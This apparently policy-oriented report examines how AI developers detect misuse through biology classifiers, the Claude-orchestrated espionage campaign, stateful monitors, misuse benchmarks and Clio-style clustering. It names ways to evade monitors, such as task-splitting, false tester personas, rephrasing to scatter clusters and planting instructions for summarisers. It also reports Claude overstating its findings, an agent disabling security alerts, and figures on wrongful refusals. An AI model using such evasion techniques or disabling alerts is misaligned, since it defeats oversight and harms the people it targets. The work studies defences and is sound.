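| ChatGPT agent, topic classifier | Text resembling ordinary traffic, with machine-made labels | Recall 96.0%, precision 73.7% |
| ChatGPT agent, reasoning monitor | Hard cases labelled by biologists: jailbreaks an earlier monitor had missed, and borderline dual-use questions | Recall 83.8%, precision 64.7% |
| GPT-5.6, all monitoring stages together | Borderline cases from real traffic, cases from OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples | Recall 94.8% overall, 87.7% for prompts, 89.7% for answers |
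| ChatGPT agent, model without monitors | Prompts by testers with relevant doctorates; a filtered sample resembling risky real traffic | Safe answers to 87.9% and 96.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, model without monitors | Synthetic, red-team and real prompts kept out of training | Safe answers to 94.3% of severe and 91.1% of dual-use prompts; 98.9% of benign prompts not refused |
| GPT-6 Astra, model without monitors | The same kinds of prompt | Safe answers to 99.8% of severe and 97.0% of dual-use prompts; 97.8% of benign prompts not refused |
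| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | BioTIER, a test by the non-profit SecureBio | Refused 66.2% (Sol) and 82.9% (Astra) of requests that should be refused; allowed 99% and 95.3% of benign ones |

*Figures that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI for GPT-5.6 and OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra. Sol is the largest GPT-5.6 model.*

Recall was measured with different tests in 2025 and 2026, so the rise from 83.8% to 94.8% may not reflect progress. The 2025 figure is for one stage on examples chosen partly because an earlier version had failed on them, while the 2026 figure is for the whole chain on a broader mixture. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says only that its reasoning monitor performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5.

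If the two 2025 figures held for the same traffic and the stages erred independently, the chain would catch about 80% of dangerous content (96.0% × 83.8%). The actual rate may differ, partly because the reasoning monitor was tested on a set full of its predecessor's failures. It would probably do better on ordinary dangerous requests, but could do worse on requests from someone who has studied it.

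The monitor's precision of 64.7% is far higher than the tiny precision that comes from searching for ten conversations among 100 million, but it depends on what proportion of OpenAI's test examples were dangerous. For every 100 dangerous examples, the monitor caught about 84 and raised about 46 false alarms. The false positive rate was therefore about 46% if the test had equal numbers of dangerous and harmless examples, or about 5% if it had nine harmless examples for each dangerous one. OpenAI doesn't give the proportion. Neither rate would apply to everyday biology questions, since the harmless examples were hard cases too.

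The GPT-5.6 figures suggest that a disguise that gets a question past the monitor also tends to help the answer get past. The monitor missed 12.3% of dangerous prompts, 10.3% of dangerous answers, and 5.2% of cases overall. OpenAI doesn't define "overall" recall, but it presumably counts a case as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or the answer. If the two kinds of miss were independent, the monitor would miss both only 1.3% of the time. The overall miss rate is roughly four times that, though the three figures may rest on partly different examples.

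### Anthropic's classifiers

The most useful figures on wrongful refusals in real traffic and on the cost of monitoring come from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In May 2025, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter tier of its safety policy. Its reasoning resembled OpenAI's. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out.

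The main real-time protection is a set of constitutional classifiers. Anthropic writes rules (the "constitution") for which content is allowed and which is forbidden, uses a language model to generate many examples of both, and trains classifiers on the examples. This avoids relying on examples from real weapons projects, which are scarce, but it means the classifiers learn from a language model's simulation of what an attacker would write. In the original design, one classifier checks the user's input and another checks the answer as the model writes it.

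Anthropic published test results in January 2025 for a version that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of real traffic, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more compute. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that increase would mean 380,000 extra refusals daily.

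Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question, so Anthropic's next version, presented in January 2026, includes a classifier that judges the whole exchange. A lightweight activation probe first screens all traffic and passes on only the exchanges that look suspicious. Anthropic reported that this system refused 0.05% of real traffic and used about one-fortieth as much computing as its baseline exchange classifier. At that rate, the system would still refuse 50,000 requests a day in the example, nearly all from people with no bad intentions.

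Anthropic also monitors conversations after the fact, to find jailbreaks that its real-time classifiers missed, and exempts some vetted customers from the blocks. The two companies' designs are therefore similar. Their figures can't show whose is better, because each company wrote its own test and decided for itself which biology counts as dangerous.

### Researchers and attackers ask the same questions

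A virologist whose cultures keep dying may type the same sentence as an attacker with the same problem. Even a better classifier couldn't tell them apart from identical text, so a developer who relies on text alone must either flag the virologist or miss the attacker.

OpenAI's refusal scores show how this choice has changed between models. GPT-5.4 answered safely on 96.1% of severe biology prompts but refused about 30% of benign ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only about 1% of benign prompts, but its safe answers to severe ones fell to 94.3%. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.4 on both measures, so training can improve the trade-off, but it has not removed it. In SecureBio's test, Astra refused many more of the dangerous requests than Sol did, but it also refused nearly 5% of the benign ones, compared with 1% for Sol.

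To do better than this, a developer needs to know who is asking. Through its Trusted Access for Biology Research programme, OpenAI checks an organisation's identity, intended use and ability to prevent misuse. For some dual-use questions, members get detailed answers that other users don't. OpenAI still monitors members' use and blocks help with weaponisation.

A monitor can also use programme membership to interpret alerts. An alert about virus growth is expected from a vetted vaccine laboratory, while the same alert from an anonymous account deserves a closer look. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two stages of monitoring leave about 1,000 harmless conversations and 8.55 dangerous ones a day. If vetting let analysts set aside 90% of the harmless ones, they would find one real case in about 13 alerts instead of one in 118. The actual gain would be smaller because the programme admits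 only organisations, so alerts from students, novelists and amateur scientists would still need review.

Vetting can also hide an attacker. Someone who steals a researcher's account, or who works in an approved laboratory and intends harm, gets more help from the model and looks less suspicious. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that the safety of the whole system would depend partly on the security of the programme's members, but it considered the risk minimal because of its strict vetting.

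For users outside the programme, the account's history has to substitute for an identity check. One question about growing a virus is weak evidence of malicious intent, but the evidence is much stronger if a user asks forty questions over two months, each a little closer to a working weapon. OpenAI says it may act against dual-use activity if it sees signs of malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes". An account's history can also change how GPT-6 Astra behaves, because OpenAI trained the model with a second, stricter boundary for refusals that OpenAI can switch on for users it has flagged as high-risk. At that boundary, Astra scored 97.7% for safe answers. If OpenAI flagged a real virologist by mistake, she would lose a useful assistant for as long as the flag stayed on her account.

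All of this assumes that an account belongs to one person, but the user of the study-help app shares one with ten thousand students. OpenAI lets companies that run such apps attach a "safety identifier" to each request, so that it can trace behaviour to an individual and restrict only him. If the study-help company doesn't include the identifier, OpenAI has to choose between tolerating him and cutting off the students. The identifier doesn't help if he spreads his questions over several apps or accounts, which is also a problem in detecting cyberattacks.

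### Signals outside the chat

A biological weapons project eventually requires physical materials and experiments. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA, and the obvious source is a company that makes it to order. Such companies commonly screen the sequences and the customers. An AI developer could therefore use their order records to learn whether a person who asked about a virus went on to acquire parts of one, which she can't learn from chat text. The same goes for the records of contract research companies and of "cloud laboratories", which run experiments for remote customers.

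OpenAI's 2025 threat model lists changes in the number and regulation of DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and contract researchers as things that could change its assessment. But the data sources OpenAI gives in describing its biological safeguards are its own traffic and accounts, social media and other public channels, and reports from testers. The description doesn't mention receiving order records from these businesses, and there is no sign that any other developer receives them.

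Linking chat records to DNA orders would be difficult. The chat company has an email address and perhaps a payment card for each user, while the DNA company often has a university's purchasing department as its customer. Both hold confidential data about customers who are almost all innocent. The people most likely to appear on both lists are working virologists, who ask dual-use questions and order DNA as part of their jobs. A simple match would mostly find them, so it would need something like the trusted-access records to exclude them. A narrower link is already possible. If OpenAI reports an extreme case to the police, investigators could ask DNA suppliers about one named person.

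An attacker who gets past the chat monitors might also get the model's help in evading DNA order screening, the later check meant to catch him. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-6 Astra without its refusals on a task about evading this screening. It scored 0.728, barely above the 0.726 of the equivalent GPT-5.6 Sol, but it produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full credit on both of the test's criteria. SecureBio's reviewers questioned how efficient and reliable that answer was, so it might not work in practice. OpenAI puts requests for help evading screening in its most serious category. They should be among the easiest to flag, because hardly anyone has a good reason to make them.

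### Would the monitors catch a real attack?

OpenAI claimed in 2025 that if ChatGPT agent gave harmful help and the real-time monitors failed to block it, the company would detect this and respond before the misuse led to severe harm. The best argument for the claim is that an attacker needs many answers. With a recall of 94.8%, the system misses about one dangerous request in 19. If misses were independent, the chance of five in a row would be less than one in a million, and someone who worked on a pathogen for two months would almost certainly set off an alert.

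Misses are probably correlated, as the GPT-5.6 figures suggest. This is why OpenAI puts most of its effort into universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards across many different requests. If an attacker has one, detection depends on whether the monitors recognise that method, and they may be hardly more likely to do so after five requests than after one.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. The institute had access to internal information that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI patched all seven before release. In a separate exercise, sixteen testers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which sixteen exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI fixed these or decided on review that the content was allowed. Four private organisations later tested GPT-6 Astra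 and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, though the company still thinks some probably exist for any model of this type.

Monitoring also depends on staff acting on alerts. OpenAI tested this by sending two days of its testers' traffic through the ordinary review process. Every tester active in those two days entered the queue for high-risk accounts, and staff banned them all. This is the only published test of the whole path from conversation to ban, and it is encouraging. But the testers were trying to get as much dangerous material as they could, and a patient attacker would make far fewer requests that stand out.

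OpenAI's evidence is also weakest on the patient attacker. The company acknowledges that a user might combine harmless-looking answers from many sessions into something dangerous. It considers the risk low because people with no background in biology gained little from ChatGPT agent in quizzes on producing anthrax and the plant toxin abrin. On abrin, those with the model scored 50.5%, against 44.7% for those without it. On anthrax, they scored 36.9%, against 37.8%. The study was designed to detect only a large effect. Each quiz also lasted just 60 minutes, so the results provide very little evidence about the attacker in OpenAI's own threat model, who persists for weeks or months.

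OpenAI reported that its monitors flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology in its own test of GPT-5.6. In an outside check, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards on, refused only 66.2% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. OpenAI's figure may still be right, because SecureBio used its own standard for what to refuse and noted that the answers Sol did give varied a good deal in how risky they were. But a recall figure can change by almost 30 points when someone else decides what counts as dangerous, so it isn't a fixed property of the monitor.

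No one knows the recall for real attackers, because it has never been measured on confirmed attacks. OpenAI's 2026 test includes conversations from real users, which makes it better than a test made only of invented conversations. But it includes only real conversations that someone noticed, so it may overstate recall for the attackers who are best at avoiding notice.

Real cases would be slow to show how many attackers the monitors miss. Suppose OpenAI learned of ten genuine attackers and found that its monitors had caught all ten. A monitor with a recall of only 74% would do that about once in twenty tries, so even a perfect record would not rule out that it misses a quarter of attackers. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI would have learned of any attacker the monitors missed. Stelling and colleagues concluded that people outside the companies have little basis for judging whether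 current practices are adequate. For biological monitoring, outsiders can see a handful of recall figures but not the test questions, the thresholds for reviewing an account, or the number of people banned.

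## The 2025 Claude espionage campaign and detection across accounts

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for having Claude write and run programs. The activity was an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. This case involved real attackers, unlike most published tests of biological monitors, so it gives some evidence about which signals remain when someone disguises each request.

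The operators built software that gave Claude one task at a time. Claude surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords, sorted the stolen data by value and kept records of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as going from surveying a system to breaking into it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In a shorter announcement, the company says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. It confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

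### How Anthropic noticed

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences, and they split the campaign into tasks that each looked legitimate. An authorised tester would have asked for much the same things, so a classifier that read a single session had little evidence to distinguish the two. Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. It doesn't say which monitor raised the alert, what threshold it used or how long the campaign had already been running.

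Over the ten days after the first alert, Anthropic mapped the full operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its analysts used Claude to process the data. The delay before the first alert is unknown. In one example from the report, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a victim's database, so a ten-day investigation can end a campaign and warn its victims but can't stop a theft that fast.

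Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse, began building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks early, and worked on new ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. It published no figures on how much these changes helped. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which its automated safeguards and investigators had found. It concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones more in how they orchestrate their work than in technical skill, and it extended its probes to cover the high-risk group's behaviour.

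### Doubts about the evidence

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Without them, defenders can't tell whether they were victims too, as Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*.

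Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This doesn't help companies without an agreement, such as a chemical manufacturer, or let outsiders check the report. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic to testify about the case that December. At the hearing, Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's frontier red team, called for "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing such information, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*.

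Critics also questioned how much of the work Claude had done. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, the founder of a security firm, who refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else can. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to step in.

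Klein's own account suggests that the 80–90% figure covers how the group carried out its attacks and leaves out the preparation. He told CyberScoop that building the software was the hardest part and that people did it, though he also thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. Anthropic based its estimate on the tempo, volume and pattern of requests to its own service, where work that people did elsewhere would hardly show up. Its announcement also misstated the speed at first, giving a peak of thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

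Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would use a closely watched American model when it could have built something privately, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen. If so, the case is weak evidence of how well Anthropic would detect attackers who wanted to stay hidden. But Graham told the committee that the group had used a sophisticated network infrastructure to get around Anthropic's safeguards and detection, as IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports. Both could be true, since a group may hide long enough to finish its work and not mind being detected later.

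### Records that connect the pieces

Each task looked like routine security work, so the evidence came from patterns across tasks. Requests came faster than a person could type them, yet the group mostly worked office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files. Klein also mentioned infrastructure that overlapped with that of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups. A developer can find links like these only by keeping several kinds of record and searching them together.

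| Record | Link it can reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Session text, with session and account identifiers | Separate tasks that form one operation | An authorised security test |
| Tool calls and the outside systems they contact | Several accounts working on the same organisation | Employees of that organisation |
| Time of each request | Machine speed; accounts that start and stop together | Ordinary coding agents; colleagues in one office |
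| Amount of data read and written | Bulk analysis of files | Business data processing |
| Sign-up, payment and access-key records | One operator behind several accounts | A company that pays for its staff |
| Network addresses and hosting | Shared infrastructure | A shared office network or privacy service |
| Files and instructions that users load repeatedly | One team passing work between sessions | Popular public templates |

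*Author's synthesis, drawing on the signals that Anthropic and CyberScoop describe.*

Every link in the table can also have a harmless cause, and the number of pairs of accounts grows much faster than the number of accounts. Suppose a service has a million accounts, and that among pairs of unrelated accounts, one in a thousand shares a network and one in a thousand works on the same outside organisation. If these coincidences are independent, one pair in a million shows both. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so about 500,000 pairs would show both by chance. The real number would be higher, because colleagues share both.

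The search is manageable when it starts from one suspicious account, as in an investigation after an alert. It then takes only a million comparisons, and on average one of them matches by chance. But this approach depends on some account having looked suspicious, which a careful attacker tries to prevent.

### A monitor that remembers other accounts

Anthropic connected the sessions after the fact. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to do it while requests were still arriving. They call their monitor stateful because it keeps a memory of earlier conversations from all users and uses it to judge each new request. It works in five steps:

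1. A standard monitor, which is a small language model with a safety prompt, reads the new request and the conversation so far and scores them between 0 and 1 for suspicion.
2. A second model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. The system compares this embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of related conversations. If the closest centre is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly towards it. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
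4. The cluster stores the text and its score. It drops exact duplicates and ranks the rest by suspicion.
5. If there is enough evidence, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations in the cluster together and decides whether to allow the new request.

The third step has a simple mathematical form. If *e* is the embedding of the request and *c* is the centre of a cluster, then

similarity = *e* · *c* (the sum of the products of their matching numbers)

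and the request joins the cluster with the highest similarity, provided that it reaches a set threshold. Using centres keeps the comparison fast. With a million stored conversations in 2,000 clusters, the system makes 2,000 comparisons per request instead of a million.

The deeper check in the fifth step runs if the new request scores high, but not high enough for an outright refusal, or if the cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious material from other sessions. The second condition requires the highest scores in the cluster to add up to a set total, and a minimum number of earlier conversations to score above a certain level. Suppose the rule is five conversations of at least 0.4 each and a total of 2.5. Five accounts that each send one request scoring 0.5 would trigger the check, although none would reach a threshold of 0.8 alone. The prompt for the deeper check also instructs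 the model to treat suspicious steps repeated across sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one.

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an automated attack in which a weaker AI model directs several copies of a stronger one, each of which sees only its own small task. The weaker model solved none of a set of hard hacking exercises alone but solved 37–40% of them with this method, so the disguised tasks did combine into working attacks. They then mixed these attacks into 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations.

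| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

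*Results from Brown and colleagues.*

At equal false positive rates, memory raised recall by about 11 percentage points in the larger test. At equal recall, it roughly halved the number of harmless conversations refused. On a measure of the slowest detections, attackers got through 25.4 harmful steps before the first refusal with memory, compared with 37.2 under the standard monitor. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than under the standard monitor, because the deeper check rarely runs.

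These are good results for a research prototype, but no large service could refuse more than 1% of its harmless conversations. The attacks were also much more common than real ones would be, with one harmful conversation for every 100 harmless ones in the harder test. Brown and colleagues say the method's advantage over a standard monitor shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large, and that the method works best if the developer can first filter out most of that traffic.

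The traffic was also simulated. The harmless part came from published collections of coding and web-browsing tasks, which presumably contain far fewer requests from professional security testers than a real service receives. On a real service, these testers would form their own clusters of requests with moderately high scores. The test's rules also counted the hacking exercises as forbidden, although security students do them legitimately.

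The definition of "caught" is generous here too, since a campaign counts once the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. This may help explain why the standard monitor did reasonably well in the table but caught the same kind of attack only about 20% of the time in another of the paper's tests. A single refusal doesn't end a campaign unless someone also investigates the accounts behind it.

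Six people with full access to the monitor's scores and clusters spent two months attacking successive versions of it, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. They found that describing related tasks in different words could scatter them over neighbouring clusters and delay the deeper check. Ambiguous old conversations also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems. Unexpectedly, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variants of the same text even after they change accounts.

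The monitor groups requests by meaning and doesn't use payment records or network addresses. This works against an attacker who sends similar requests, but GTG-1002's tasks ranged from surveying networks to sorting databases, so the monitor might have put them in different clusters. Account and network records could have linked them. For biology questions, the clusters can be too broad. If the user of the study-help app spread his questions about viruses over five accounts, they would probably fall into one cluster, along with questions from thousands of students revising the same chapter.

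### Catching misuse at the right moment

A monitor can also remember more of a single conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests how this affects whether and when monitors notice misuse. It uses about 6,200 records of an AI agent working with a user and with tools such as email. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In others, a tool returns text with a hidden instruction from an outsider, and the agent obeys it. The set also includes harmless counterparts and versions in which the agent refuses partway through. The records are synthetic. The scenarios came from earlier test sets, and one AI model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools' output.

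Each harmful record has a labelled "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the action that carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and passes the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls within the window. For split requests, a language model decided where the window opens. On 40 records labelled twice, the two labels agreed on the exact message only 67.5% of the time, so small differences in the timing scores mean little.

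Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations, which differed in how much of the conversation they saw and what they judged. These are the results for four of them, all run on Gemma 4:

| What the monitor sees and judges | Split requests: caught | Split requests: caught in window | Hidden instructions: caught | Hidden instructions: caught in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
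| Whole conversation; the intent behind the tasks | 95.6% | 16.6% | None within the limit | None within the limit |
| Whole conversation; the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotations picked from the conversation; the agent's behaviour | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

*Results from Pramod and colleagues, with at most 10% of harmless records flagged.*

When the monitors could see the earlier messages, they caught about 95% of split attacks, up from 78%. For hidden instructions, whether the monitor judged the agent's intent or its actions mattered more than how much context it saw. The monitor that judged intent couldn't separate agents that obeyed the instruction from those that ignored it, presumably because the malicious text was present in both cases. Even at its best setting, it flagged 63% of the harmless records. With the same amount of context, monitoring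 worked very well when the monitor judged the agent's actions.

The 10% limit makes the comparison fair. A monitor could catch every attack by flagging every conversation, but a developer can stop or review only a small part of the harmless traffic. Pramod and colleagues also avoided measures such as the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, because misuse is far more common in a benchmark than in real life. The limit is useful for ranking monitors but much too loose for a large service.

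Most of the badly timed flags on split requests came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Whether that is a fault depends on what the monitor is for. Early flags will annoy a company whose agent is interrupted during an ordinary job, but a developer watching for pathogen design would prefer them. The monitors that judged actions also flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, on most of the models tested. These count as false positives in the benchmark because nothing harmful happened, but a developer who reviews accounts would want to know that someone had tried.

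### What first exposed later campaigns

The benchmark uses conversations that someone has already collected. Developers' threat reports show how real campaigns are discovered, but they cover only the ones that developers caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company reports that the methods it had documented in GTG-1002 have since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

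The report is most specific about first clues in its cases of political influence, and several of those clues came from outside the chat logs:

- *GTG-04001*, a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, produced text that mostly looked like the work of a local journalist. Anthropic found it after a tip from the investigators of the All Eyes on Wagner project.
- *GTG-54002* ran about 70 fake news sites for paying clients. It gave itself away when its sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, and their shared hosting let Anthropic trace them to one account.
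- *GTG-84005*, which sold election manipulation in Malaysia, and *GTG-24015*, a group of people writing for Russian state media, came to light through Anthropic's internal detections. The report doesn't say what those detections picked up.
- *GTG-54006* was one man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts. Anthropic found him in an internal investigation. His software always asked for the same batch of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts, a habit that would connect the accounts even if nothing in their sign-up records did.

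These examples can't show how often each kind of clue works, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they aren't typical. Anthropic also reports finding no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos. That could mean their safeguards work well or Anthropic missed some misuse.

A monitor may have little time to respond to a cyberattack. In one case in the report, a group went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Account records can also mislead. A French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and rotated the keys so that his requests blended in with the owners' requests. A search for linked accounts would have led first to those customers.

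## Searching usage data for risks nobody listed

A classifier for pathogen design or hacking can find only the kinds of misuse its makers thought to describe. O'Brien and colleagues wanted staff to be able to raise an alarm without a predefined trigger, but no analyst can read 100 million conversations a day to spot an odd trend. Analysts need a tool that first shows them what people are doing, so that they can then judge whether it is dangerous.

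Anthropic presented such a tool, Clio, in December 2024. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compares the tool to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who they are. Analysts in other fields already used similar techniques to sort large collections of text, and Anthropic applied them to the traffic of a major AI assistant.

### From conversations to clusters

Clio first extracts facets, attributes of a conversation such as its language, length or the user's task. A simple program can count the messages, but summarising the task requires a language model, which is instructed to leave out private details. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers like those Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor uses to compare requests.

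A standard algorithm called *k*-means then sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters, often many thousands. It places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats these steps until little changes. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

total = sum, over all conversations, of (distance to the cluster's centre)²

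A language model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details. Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any whose description still reveals private details. The analyst sees the remaining clusters on a map and can colour them by size, growth or safety score. At 2024 prices, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so covering 100 million a day would cost about $49,000 a day.

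| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the summaries accurate? | 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful | 96% accurate |
| Do conversations belong in their clusters? | 5,904 assignments, checked by hand | About 97% correct |
| Do Claude and people agree on which conversations are concerning? | The same 200 conversations | Rank correlation of 0.84 |
| Does Clio recover known topics in ordinary conversations? | 19,476 synthetic conversations on 20 topics | 94% correct |
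| Does it recover them in harmful ones? | 19,488 synthetic conversations on 18 topics | 84% correct |

*Results from Tamkin and colleagues.*

Tamkin and colleagues blame poor test data for part of the drop to 84%, because Claude tends to avoid writing harmful material. But each harmful topic had about a thousand conversations, so the test only shows that Clio can sort common kinds of misuse. It doesn't show that Clio would detect a kind with only ten examples.

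### What Anthropic found with Clio

Clio revealed a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Another cluster contained sexual role-play from many accounts that used the same complex prompt. Investigators also used Clio to find accounts reselling access to Claude. In each case, authorised staff examined the conversations before Anthropic acted, because the company doesn't punish anyone based on a cluster alone.

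Anthropic also used Clio when it thought unforeseen problems were likely, such as after it first let Claude operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules forbid. These findings show that Clio can reveal misuse that can't be seen in any single conversation, but they all involve large-scale misuse, and none came close to a catastrophe.

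Clio can also reveal errors in a developer's classifiers. Anthropic had Claude score a random sample of 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average score with how often the safety classifiers had flagged it. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged conversations about résumés, network programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and had often missed translations of sexual content. Because this method checks the classifiers only against Claude's scores, it would miss a danger that both Claude and the classifiers overlook.

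By 2026, other methods had extended this approach. Brown and colleagues' monitor clusters requests as they arrive, whereas Clio analyses a batch afterwards. Anthropic developed a way to examine one user's activity in more depth, and OpenAI began rerunning past conversations with new models.

### Summarising everything one user does

A user who has Claude click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes Anthropic's method for telling such cases apart.

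A language model first summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, even when it includes long texts and many screenshots. The summary covers what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, describing the kinds of use and possible harms and citing typical interactions. The report also assigns a level of harm, and this rating helps determine whether a person reviews the case. The reviewer reads the report, then the cited interactions and a random sample of the rest. The random sample helps the reviewer check the report, because the model chose the citations to support its own conclusions.

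The model has instructions to flag a list of known harms and anything else that is plainly harmful. This led it to flag attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover. A classifier trained only on the list might well have missed them.

Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to assess harm. Sumers and colleagues also measured precision and recall for the reports on whole users, but published no figures and said only that the reports were highly reliable in practice. Apart from the work of known testers, the worst behaviour they found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. That could mean there was little serious misuse at the time, or that the method missed some.

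Random errors in the summaries would matter little. If 2% are incomplete, a user with 200 interactions has about four bad summaries, and a long campaign would still show up in the rest. Errors caused by an attacker are more worrying, because the summariser reads text that the user wrote. An attacker could include instructions to describe his work as routine, and a trick that worked once might work on every summary. Anthropic keeps the summariser's exact prompt secret to make such attacks harder. Reports on individual users also work poorly when one person has many accounts. The man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts would have produced 29 reports, each covering a small part of his operation.

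In 2025 Anthropic was extending the method to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to help its experts review usage and refine their threat models.

### Replaying real conversations

A model can also develop harmful behaviors that nobody listed, even when its users mean no harm. In a case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

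OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to look for such habits before release. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each off after a user message. The new model writes the next answer in place of the original answer. An automated audit searches these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and other models count the known kinds to predict how common each will be. After release, OpenAI repeats the measurements on live traffic to check its predictions.

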